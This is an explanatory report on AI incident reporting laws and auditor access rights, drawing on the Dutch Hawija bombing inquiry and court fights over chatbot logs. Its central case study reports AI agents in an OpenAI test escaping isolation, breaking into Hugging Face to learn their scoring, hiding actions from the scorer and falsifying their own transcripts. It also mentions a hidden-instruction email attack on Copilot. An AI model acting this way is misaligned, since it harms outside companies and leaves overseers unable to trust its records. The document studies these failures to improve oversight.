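Most AI systems have no equivalent of the crash reports. Three recent laws require some developers to report incidents, but each covers only certain systems or harms. "Frontier" models here are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest developers can afford.

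| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
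| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| What the public sees | An annual summary without names, from 2027 | An annual report by the office | Article 73 requires no publication |

Only California's duty is fully in operation. New York's begins on 1 January 2027, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 has had little to apply to. A separate EU duty already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

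California's definition explains why the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led to no mandatory report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
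- a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less damage than that. The fourth kind of reportable incident comes closest, but it concerns deception of the developer, and Hugging Face was an outside victim. OpenAI could argue that its agents had not deceived it in the way the law describes, or had not raised the risk of catastrophe enough. On that reading, a developer would not always have to report that its AI system had broken into another company's computers.

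The same definition would probably exclude a chatbot that encourages one user to commit suicide, because the developer has not lost control of the model in the ordinary sense and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A count of zero critical safety incidents in California for a year would therefore be as poor a measure of the harm AI had done there as US Southern Command's zero is of the harm done by the boat strikes.

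The EU's definition is much broader. It includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It could cover a bank's model unfairly refusing a shopkeeper a loan, since credit scoring counts as high-risk. But the provider must first notice the breach and find at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. A provider that checks its own logs only for crashes and error messages would not notice this kind of breach.

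Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Without this rule, a developer could repair the fault and leave nothing to examine. SB 53's reporting rules have no equivalent.

The deadlines are strict compared with past delays. The Mosul strike took more than three and a half years to enter the military's official count, and some of Tesla's narratives stayed hidden for about ten months. But California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of it, so a company with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still report late or not at all. California must, however, give the public a way to report incidents, which could work like Airwars' referrals to the US military.

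The public will learn about incidents later than regulators do. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, so the first public mention of an incident in early 2027 might be in a 2028 summary that doesn't name the company. One reason for this secrecy is that a detailed account of a security failure could help someone repeat it.

It will also prevent outsiders from checking the summary. The Pentagon's annual report gives the date and place of each strike it accepts, so outsiders can see which of Airwars' incidents are missing from it. They couldn't do the same with a statement that California received three reports last year. Tesla's crash reports gave outsiders more to check, even with the narratives blacked out, because each one referred to a separate event at a named company.

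## Investigators admitted to the organisation's own records

Organisations sometimes let outside investigators examine the records behind an official account. The Dutch government did this for an air strike in Iraq, and OpenAI did it for a break-in by its own AI agents. Both groups saw far more than Airwars or Reuters could, but they still depended on the organisation to find the right files and hand them over.

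### The Dutch commission on Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. Explosives stored at the factory blew up too, destroying much of the surrounding area and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch public did not learn that its air force was responsible until October 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC reported it.

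Parliament voted unanimously for an inquiry in May 2020. The Dutch Safety Board declined to conduct it because its governing law did not allow it to, so that November the government appointed an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. The commission was asked how the strike came to kill civilians and what lessons the Netherlands should draw (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025). It read this mandate broadly and added 15 questions of its own, including whether ministers had answered parliament fully and correctly.

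The commission obtained thousands of documents, some secret. They included emails, minutes of the ministry's steering group on missions, the public prosecutor's file and two US inquiries into the deaths. It also used Airwars' collection of local reports from June 2015. It held 31 formal interviews, all voluntary, with Dutch military staff, officials and politicians, and met survivors and bereaved relatives in Baghdad and later in Hawija.

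The commission did not get everything it asked for. The military intelligence service refused a request for files on the integrity of the targeting process, saying it had already answered the commission's questions, but the commission disagreed. The former defence minister's emails and WhatsApp messages were no longer available. US Central Command cancelled a planned visit at the last minute, though its targeting experts spoke to the commission by video.

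The commission concluded that the intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives in the factory. It also found that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk by approving the strike with limited intelligence and a residential area nearby.

The commission also found that Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister in 2015, had given MPs incomplete and incorrect information about the type of missions the F-16s flew, how they came to use their weapons and how many civilians had died, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). For example, Hennis told MPs that the pilot could have called off the attack if worried about the risks, but the commission found that the pilot had no say.

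According to the parliamentary motion *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en bijbehorende verantwoording* (Nordkamp and Van Baarle, 2025), the commission concluded that the cabinet had repeatedly given parliament incorrect, incomplete and late information. In 2017 and 2018 the ministry told MPs about investigations into possible civilian deaths but left out the places, dates and numbers. Yet the US military had judged the reports of civilian deaths at Hawija credible by 12 June 2015, and the ministry had an unredacted copy of that assessment in its archive.

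The inquiry took four years. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) received the report on 27 January 2025 and passed the findings to parliament the same day. Security checks, the pandemic and the danger of travelling to Hawija caused delays, but the search for documents went on until December 2024. Outside the inquiry, the Dutch peace organisation PAX interviewed more than 100 survivors in 2021 with Utrecht University and the Iraqi group Al-Ghad, two years before the commission could visit the town.

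### The video that the ministry said it had overwritten

From early 2021 the commission asked for footage that a Dutch F-16 had filmed over Hawija on the morning after the strike. In an addendum to its report, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) sets out the answers it received:

- In June 2021, military staff at Volkel air base said that no such flight had taken place.
- In October 2021, the ministry's own list of documents marked the footage as present and classified.
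- In November 2022, the ministry wrote that staff had judged the footage not worth keeping and had overwritten it the next day.

In March 2025, two months after the report came out, the newspaper de Volkskrant quoted an anonymous senior defence official who found the last answer implausible. Three days later the minister phoned Sorgdrager to say that the footage had turned up at Leeuwarden air base. A ministry team had collected a copy in September 2024, made it searchable and passed it to the central defence archive that November. The commission was still working at the time and had asked the same archive for the footage, but nobody told the commission about the copy.

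The commission had already seen part of the footage. On the visit when staff denied that the flight had taken place, they gave the commission a DVD with a video of the attack. The video was two minutes and 17 seconds long and included 26 seconds from that flight. The commission now thinks someone edited the compilation to publicise a successful strike.

The full recording, more than four minutes long, shows in clear daylight that the explosion wiped out the whole industrial zone and destroyed or damaged parts of the neighbouring residential areas. The footage matters because the Dutch commander had suspected civilian deaths but left this suspicion out of the report to the public prosecutor, later explaining that there was no visible proof. If the report had mentioned it, the prosecutor would have had to investigate.

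Poor archiving could explain much of this. The ministry told the commission that the mission archive was at a military history institute, but the institute's director said it had never been there. When the commission finally received what was supposed to be the archive, it was a USB stick full of unreadable digits, followed by a DVD that held fire instructions and purchase orders but nothing specific about the strike. Still, the ministry had stated as fact that the footage no longer existed, and the commission had no way to check this. The error came out only through a leak to a newspaper.

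The government then appointed another commission, under a decree in the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2025), to trace what had happened to the footage between June 2015 and March 2025. The Ministerie van Defensie told parliament that this inquiry finished on 30 December 2025. Sorgdrager's commission reopened its own work, but it had destroyed the signed interview records four weeks after publishing its report, as its protocol required. It could therefore check the new footage only against a thematic summary of the interviews.

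An AI company might tell an auditor that it has already deleted a log. The auditor should check that claim too, and could ask who deleted the log and when, whether backups exist, and whether anyone had made an extract from it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined in breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this mainly to learn how the test would score them. The agents were part of a test rather than a customer product, but they still harmed an outside company.

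OpenAI let three outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits and set out their terms and findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

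OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It provided about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote down along the way, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers and spoke to nine of them in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

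They also could not use the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not access it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out rerunning the model to see whether it would behave the same way.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimated was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR states on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

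### What the investigators found

The two sides had agreed on seven questions.

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%), which the public can also use |
| What were their instructions? | To solve exercises in exploiting software, each by one specified route |
| What happened, and in what order? | Agents started using the main message board on 8 July, turned to Hugging Face in large numbers on 11 July and lost access on 13 July |
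| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted information about the scoring, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task |
| Did they hide what they did? | Yes, mainly from the automated scorer; there was less evidence of attempts to deceive people |
| Did they work together? | Yes, extensively |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes; an estimated 30–40% of the exercises had no solution by the permitted route, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

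Outsiders could not have found out how the agents reasoned. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers, but not why. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of motive than the confessions that users posted on X, because the agents wrote it before and during the attack, not in reply to an accusation. It may still leave out some of their motives.

METR added the last question at OpenAI's request. The question is reasonable, but the answer puts part of the responsibility on the people who designed the exercises. The agreement left out the matching question of whether OpenAI's safeguards should have stopped the agents. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how far the break-in had reached, whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone else, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

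Some of these omissions matter a lot to outsiders. METR mentions in passing that the agents had also broken into a computer that another company's customer was renting. Its report is not evidence that there were no further victims, because METR was not allowed to look for them.

### Checking for missing records

Investigators who get their records from the party under investigation need a way to tell whether any are missing. To check, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched its transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If it often failed to find the author, many transcripts had to be missing.

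By the end of the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 sampled messages were about Hugging Face, and the investigators could find out who wrote only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

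OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them every transcript it could find that mentioned the main message board during the test. METR found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages in a new sample of 100. It traced another six to agents in this set of transcripts without finding the exact action, often because part of the agent's transcript was missing. METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

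A sample of 100 is slightly too small to support the first of these figures. If the true share were 95%, a result as good as 99 out of 100 would still occur occasionally. For the 93 exact matches, the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. But sampling error could not explain the rise from 30%.

The check is much like comparing two lists of the dead, and it has the same weakness when the lists share a source. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and it selected the final transcripts by searching for the message board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would probably be missing from both sets. METR found agents communicating elsewhere, though its searches suggested that this was a small share of the total.

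The records may also have changed before METR saw them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July and has said that by 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over some of the systems that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule this out.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made the record show something that did not happen. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, apparently aimed at the automated scorer. Even so, an agent that can alter the record of its own actions poses a problem that casualty investigators do not have. Weapons cannot alter the US military's strike logs, although those logs have gaps and typing errors. An auditor of AI agents therefore also needs records that the agent could not reach, such as those of the company it attacked.

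### What the later visits changed

After the first visit, METR told OpenAI that it could not draw confident conclusions. It had received the full copy of the message board late on the last day and did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. After the second visit, it still could not tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was.

Using the larger set of transcripts from the third visit, the investigators linked most messages to their authors and worked out how the agents' joint projects had developed. They discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that a recurring term in the messages, which they had assumed referred to a phase of some project, was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

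METR might easily have published without the additional data. On 3 August it offered to proceed with the data it had if it could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted because gathering everything would take much longer. OpenAI changed its mind after METR warned in its second draft that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. METR's freedom to publish that warning seems to have been more effective than a polite request for data, though OpenAI also deserves credit for confirming the gap and filling it.

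The Hawija commission had a government decree behind it and made repeated requests for four years, but it learned what was missing only after a newspaper intervened. It had no equivalent of the 100-message check, though the two investigations also differed in other ways.

| | Hawija commission | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Government decree, after a vote in parliament | Agreement with OpenAI |
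| Questions | Two, to which the commission added 15 | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Period examined | 2014 to 2020 | 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Time from start to first report | Four years | Four weeks |
| Control over the text | The ministry reviewed confidential material, only to declassify it | OpenAI could remove anything non-public |

### Using an AI model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, often running to several million tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They then read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

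They caught some serious mistakes. The model once left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another time, it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent disguised a malicious contribution to Hugging Face as something harmless, the model's summary did not make the deception clear.

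The results also depended on how the investigators worded their instructions. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, but some earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. The 20% figure is best read as a minimum because METR thinks the model applied the criteria too narrowly.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for the analysis, because it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack and was made by OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but doubted that it would have noticed if the model had. Repeating part of the work with another developer's model would have been a useful check. An openly available model could have run on OpenAI's own computers, so the transcripts would not have had to leave the company.

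METR was less sure of its conclusions than it would be for a simpler incident that people could study by hand. But it could not have done the work in six days without AI, so the better comparison is with a much smaller investigation, in which three people would have read a few dozen excerpts without knowing how typical they were.

The investigators could test some of the automated work against known answers, although no such answers exist for judgements about an agent's motives. For example, the transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They then hid some of the known times and tried to predict them. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, although the worst was nine hours out.

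### Three accounts of the same break-in

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and the agreement did not cover checking it. The table compares what each organisation reported, or was in a position to know, about five points that METR discusses.

| Point | OpenAI | Hugging Face | METR |
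|---|---|---|---|
| When the attack ended | Last meaningful attack on 13 July | Cut off access on 13 July | Transcripts support this date |
| Whether agents managed to create Hugging Face accounts | Had not observed it | Could check its own account records | Saw attempts |
| Why the agents attacked | Holds the transcripts | Could not see the agents' reasoning | Studied the transcripts |
| Whether agents had used unauthorised message boards before | Yes, in training since May | Could not see this | Outside the agreement |
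| Whether agents broke into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Yes | Could not see this | Outside the agreement |

The end date is the best supported of the five, because Hugging Face's records support it and did not come from OpenAI. Agreement between OpenAI and METR is weaker evidence. METR worked from OpenAI's data, and OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation for its own report, so an error in the data could appear in both.

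Hugging Face's account is also the best check on how much damage the agents did. An agent's transcript might record that a command appeared to work, while the server's logs could show what it changed. But Hugging Face has reasons to play down a security failure, and neither of the other two accounts could fully correct for that. METR had evidence from the agents' side but had agreed not to assess the extent of the break-in.

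The public has only OpenAI's word for the last two points. Both are admissions that make the company look worse, which is a reason to believe them but not to assume they are complete. OpenAI says it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems that day, and METR was not allowed to check whether one had done so earlier.

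### Whether it set a good precedent

METR has good reason to call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI brought in outsiders within three weeks of the attack, while its own staff were still working out what had happened. It shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and supplied more data when METR showed that the first sets were too narrow. Readers also know exactly what METR could not examine, because OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could publish the scope and terms.

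The main objection is that OpenAI had too much control. It set the dates, supplied all the data, and could veto any question or cut text from the report. An investigation on those terms can be accurate in everything it reports and still leave the company's own conduct largely unexamined. The report explains at length what the agents did wrong, but has very little on who at OpenAI could have noticed the message boards, which had existed since May, or why nobody stopped the test sooner.

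METR also depends on companies inviting it back. In a footnote, it acknowledges being aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Few auditors are this candid, but METR does not identify the judgement calls, so readers cannot tell whether they involved minor wording changes or leaving something out.

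The Hawija commission faced less of this pressure because it didn't need another invitation from the Defence Ministry. It was free to criticise the ministry, and wrote that the ministry had kept sending it from one place to another. Permanent investigators with a legal right to enter AI companies would have similar freedom. Until they exist, a company that dislikes one investigator's report can choose a different investigator next time or decide not to invite one at all.

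## Access rights an AI incident auditor needs

A law that let investigators into AI companies would have to define what they could see. Full access would lead to long disputes over privacy and trade secrets, and an auditor can settle many incident claims with far less.

### Matching evidence to claims

Suppose a travel insurer offers its customers an assistant that runs on another company's model. For several weeks, the assistant wrongly tells some customers that their policies cover cancelled flights. The table lists five claims the insurer might make, one of each type.

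| The insurer's claim | Evidence that would refute it | Evidence that would confirm it | Least access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| This conversation never took place | One authenticated transcript | A complete log without the conversation | The customer's account to refute it, the full logs to confirm it |
| The assistant misadvised 12 customers | A random sample that implies many more | A very large sample with almost no further cases | Logs of all conversations, including those nobody flagged |
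| An outdated document caused the errors | The same errors with the current document | Errors that stop when only the document changes | Logs, stored documents and use of the exact model version |
| Nobody lost money | One customer with a loss | Interviews with a sample of those affected, and claims records | A way to contact customers |
| An update has fixed the fault | The same error after the update | Tests of both versions, and a random sample of later conversations | Both versions, change records and later logs |

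Most of these claims are easier to refute than to confirm. A customer can refute the first by reloading the conversation in front of the auditor, but confirming it requires the whole log and some assurance that nothing is missing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that OpenAI lets users attach a conversation's ID to a complaint so that its staff can find the matching log. To look for missing conversations, an auditor could collect these IDs from complaints and check that the log contains every one.

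Ezell and colleagues focus mainly on claims about cause and divide the possible causes into three groups, all of which can contribute to a single incident. System factors are built into the product, such as its training data, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors arise in a particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a malicious web page. "Cognitive errors" are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, and the term does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

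The insurer blames a contextual factor, the outdated document. The log should show which document the assistant retrieved before each wrong answer. If it retrieved the current policy, the insurer's explanation is wrong, and the model may have misread the exclusions. If it retrieved the old one, the auditor can repeat the questions on the same model version, replacing only the document. Consistently correct answers would support the insurer's explanation. Change records might still reveal a second cause, such as an instruction to reassure customers, added the day before the errors began.

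The model's written reasoning may also provide clues, though Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Even full access doesn't guarantee an explanation. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI's best guess was that several changes that each seemed beneficial had combined to cause the problem.

The auditor also needs records from both companies, because the insurer holds the documents and instructions while the developer knows what changed in the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together, and found that access to information strongly influenced how people designed these audits. About two-thirds of the publications proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one, so auditors have little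 experience to draw on.

Logs can't show whether anyone lost money, so the auditor has to ask customers and compare their answers with the claims the insurer rejected. To protect customers' privacy, the insurer could forward the auditor's letters without sharing their addresses, as long as the auditor could check that the letters went out.

Staff interviews also provide information that records leave out. For example, a change record may show that someone edited the assistant's instructions on a certain day, but not that a colleague had warned against it.

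To check that a fault has been fixed, an auditor needs evidence from before and after the repair. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning, and records of the old defences and the patch to judge whether the fix was adequate.

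### From 12 customers to about 1,500 cases

The insurer found its 12 customers by searching its logs for the words "cancelled flight". The search did not flag another million conversations from the same weeks. An auditor picks 2,000 of these at random, reads them and finds three more in which the assistant gave the wrong advice. One customer had asked about a "scrapped" flight, one had misspelt "cancelled" and one had written in Polish. Scaling up gives:

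3 / 2,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,500

The estimate is based on only three cases, so its 95% range is wide, from about 300 to 4,400. If the true number were 300, a sample of this size would contain 0.6 cases on average, and the chance of finding three or more would be only about 2.5%. If it were 4,400, the sample would contain 8.8 cases on average, and the chance of finding three or fewer would also be about 2.5%.

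Even the bottom of that range is 25 times the insurer's figure, so the auditor can reject the claim without knowing the true number. That conclusion would hold even if a second reviewer considered one of the three answers acceptable, which would lower the estimate to 1,000, with a range of about 120 to 3,600. These are counts of conversations, so a customer who asked twice could appear twice.

The auditor could get a more precise estimate by sampling only conversations in which the fault could do harm. Suppose only 50,000 of the conversations involved customers whose policies exclude cancelled flights, and all 1,500 cases are among them. A sample of 2,000 from that group would contain about 60 cases and narrow the range to roughly 1,150 to 1,900. To identify the group, the auditor would also need to match the conversations to policy records.

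Confirming the insurer's figure would take far more work. Even if the auditor had found no cases in the 2,000 conversations, there could still have been up to about 1,500. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 12 missed cases, the auditor would have to read about 220,000 conversations.

The auditor relied on several rights to get this result.

| Right | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
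| To see conversations the insurer had not flagged | The auditor could only recheck the original 12 |
| To choose the sample | The insurer could leave out the worst week |
| To read the full text | A summary or keyword search could repeat the insurer's mistake |
| To see the policy terms in force at the time | The auditor could not tell which answers were wrong |
| To stop the insurer from deleting logs | The earliest conversations could disappear during the audit |

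None of this required the model's weights or source code, and a right to inspect the model but not the logs would have been almost useless here.

### Keeping records long enough

The insurer's customers may not discover the bad advice until an airline cancels their flight months later. By then the logs may have been deleted. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

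Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when someone needs to investigate. They also suggest a longer default for riskier uses, such as financial decisions. This seems a sensible compromise, because an extension can't help a customer who complains after the default period has ended and the logs have been deleted. The insurer's default period should probably last at least as long as its policies.

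Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that none fully set out what people must preserve when they stop an AI system. This gap is serious because an emergency shutdown can itself destroy short-lived evidence. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence.

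A useful preservation notice would require the developer to keep the logs, the exact model version, its settings and instructions, the stored documents and the change records. If the developer keeps the logs but deletes the old model version, the auditor can still count the bad answers but can't test what caused them.

### Freedom of information

Freedom of information laws let people request records from public bodies. The New York Times got the US military's casualty files this way, but similar efforts in Britain have yielded less.

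Britain accepts only one civilian death from its war against Islamic State, in a drone strike in Syria in March 2018. Airwars asked the Ministry of Defence for every document assessing the harm. The ministry refused, and the information regulator, the ICO (2022), upheld the refusal on defence and international relations grounds. Airwars took the case to a tribunal and lost in January 2026.

The case did produce some useful information. The tribunal found that the lack of any published procedure for assessing civilian harm could undermine public confidence, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*. The London Review of Books' *Benefit of the Doubt* recounts that an official from the department that oversaw the strikes did not know, when asked at the hearing, what standard of proof the military used for civilian casualties.

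Records the government had released under the same law also cast doubt on the one death it accepts. They list the air force's strikes that killed militants, and Airwars found no British strike on that day. The US-led Coalition had reviewed the same strike and concluded that it harmed no civilians at the reported location. A simple list of strikes had raised a serious question about the official account without revealing anything secret.

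Governments can also stop releasing such lists. The ministry gave statistics on its armed drones to Drone Wars, a British monitoring group, from 2010 until January 2023.

These laws generally apply only to public bodies, so they could help someone investigate a benefits agency's chatbot but not the insurer's. They might also cover reports that a company has filed with a regulator, unless the law exempts those reports, as California's does.

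### Court discovery

Discovery lets each side in a lawsuit demand relevant evidence from the other. The largest dispute over chatbot logs began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Other publishers brought similar cases. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes breaches of intellectual property rights, and part of the dispute is about the size of an incident. OpenAI had called ChatGPT's reproduction of articles "a rare bug", and the publishers wanted the logs to find out how often it happened.

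The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and, in a November 2025 letter, asked the court to let the two sides discuss narrowing the logs for relevance (OpenAI, 2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the logs and produce only conversations involving the publishers, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

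OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. The publishers had first asked for output logs in the spring of 2024 and got usable ones about 20 months later.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the copying of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter could make the original problem look rarer than it was. Wang also found that OpenAI's designated witness had not prepared properly for questioning, as the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. An auditor's right to interview staff would need to include the people who know the answers.

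The publishers make more serious accusations in a motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit, some of them after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve all output logs. They also say that OpenAI told the court it had no way to search its logs for their articles when it had already run such searches.

OpenAI rejects this account. It said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that they had mischaracterised events and were treating routine discovery practices as misconduct (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). Wang's findings about the redactions and the witness are better established than the publishers' wider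 claim of deliberate concealment.

According to the publishers, OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million conversations in the agreed sample. They say it had deleted the originals of over a million, and replaced the rest because of a processing error. They also say the final sample contained too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. Replacing records can bias a random sample if the missing ones differ from the rest. An auditor should ask the company to mark missing records as missing, then work out how much the missing records could change the result.

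Discovery can force a company to hand over far more than it would volunteer. But it requires a lawsuit, which few of the insurer's customers could afford over one cancelled flight, and the public may learn little of what is handed over. For example, many key figures about OpenAI's logs are blacked out in the public copy of the publishers' motion.

### Regulators' powers

Regulators can demand evidence without waiting for a lawsuit. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can compel companies to provide documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, which could include falsely claiming that an AI fault is fixed. In 2023 the commission alleged that facial recognition software at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false matches, sometimes flagging the same person at dozens of stores, a pattern no single customer could have noticed. But the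 commission usually keeps evidence confidential while it investigates, so outsiders may learn nothing unless it brings a case or announces a settlement.

The EU has gone further for general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers to evaluate them, either to check a provider's compliance with the law or to investigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or to its source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of the detailed rules also listed internal access, model weights and the hosting infrastructure.

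These powers seem better suited to testing a model than to reconstructing an incident. The Commission can separately request documents and information from the provider, and access to the hosting infrastructure might also include logs. But for the insurer's assistant, the insurer would hold many of the most useful records, and it is not the model's provider.

The first real test of the EU AI Office's powers concerns AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and three other companies. Euronews reported in October that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the law applies, because it contains an exemption for research. If they are right, a company could harm outsiders while testing its AI and not be subject to these powers.

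The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. It is too early to tell whether the new powers will produce evidence METR did not already have.

### Rights for researchers and testers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers some access to data from online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data to study systemic risks. Platforms must also let qualifying researchers collect public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing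 researchers' access to public data.

This could help researchers study the images that Grok posted on X, but the insurer's assistant is neither a platform nor a search engine. An auditor looking into one customer's complaint would probably not qualify either, because the research must concern systemic risks.

People who test AI systems from outside need protection more than access. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy is about security flaws, so it may not cover someone who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. It also does not stop a company from closing a tester's account or suing the tester. A judge dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2024, but only after about eight months, a long time for a small non-profit to face a claim over its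 research.

A better rule would protect testers who use their own accounts, avoid other people's data and give the company a chance to fix dangerous flaws before the testers publish. It could also stop companies from closing testers' accounts in retaliation. It would not make a company keep the old model version available, so testers would need a separate right to access that version.

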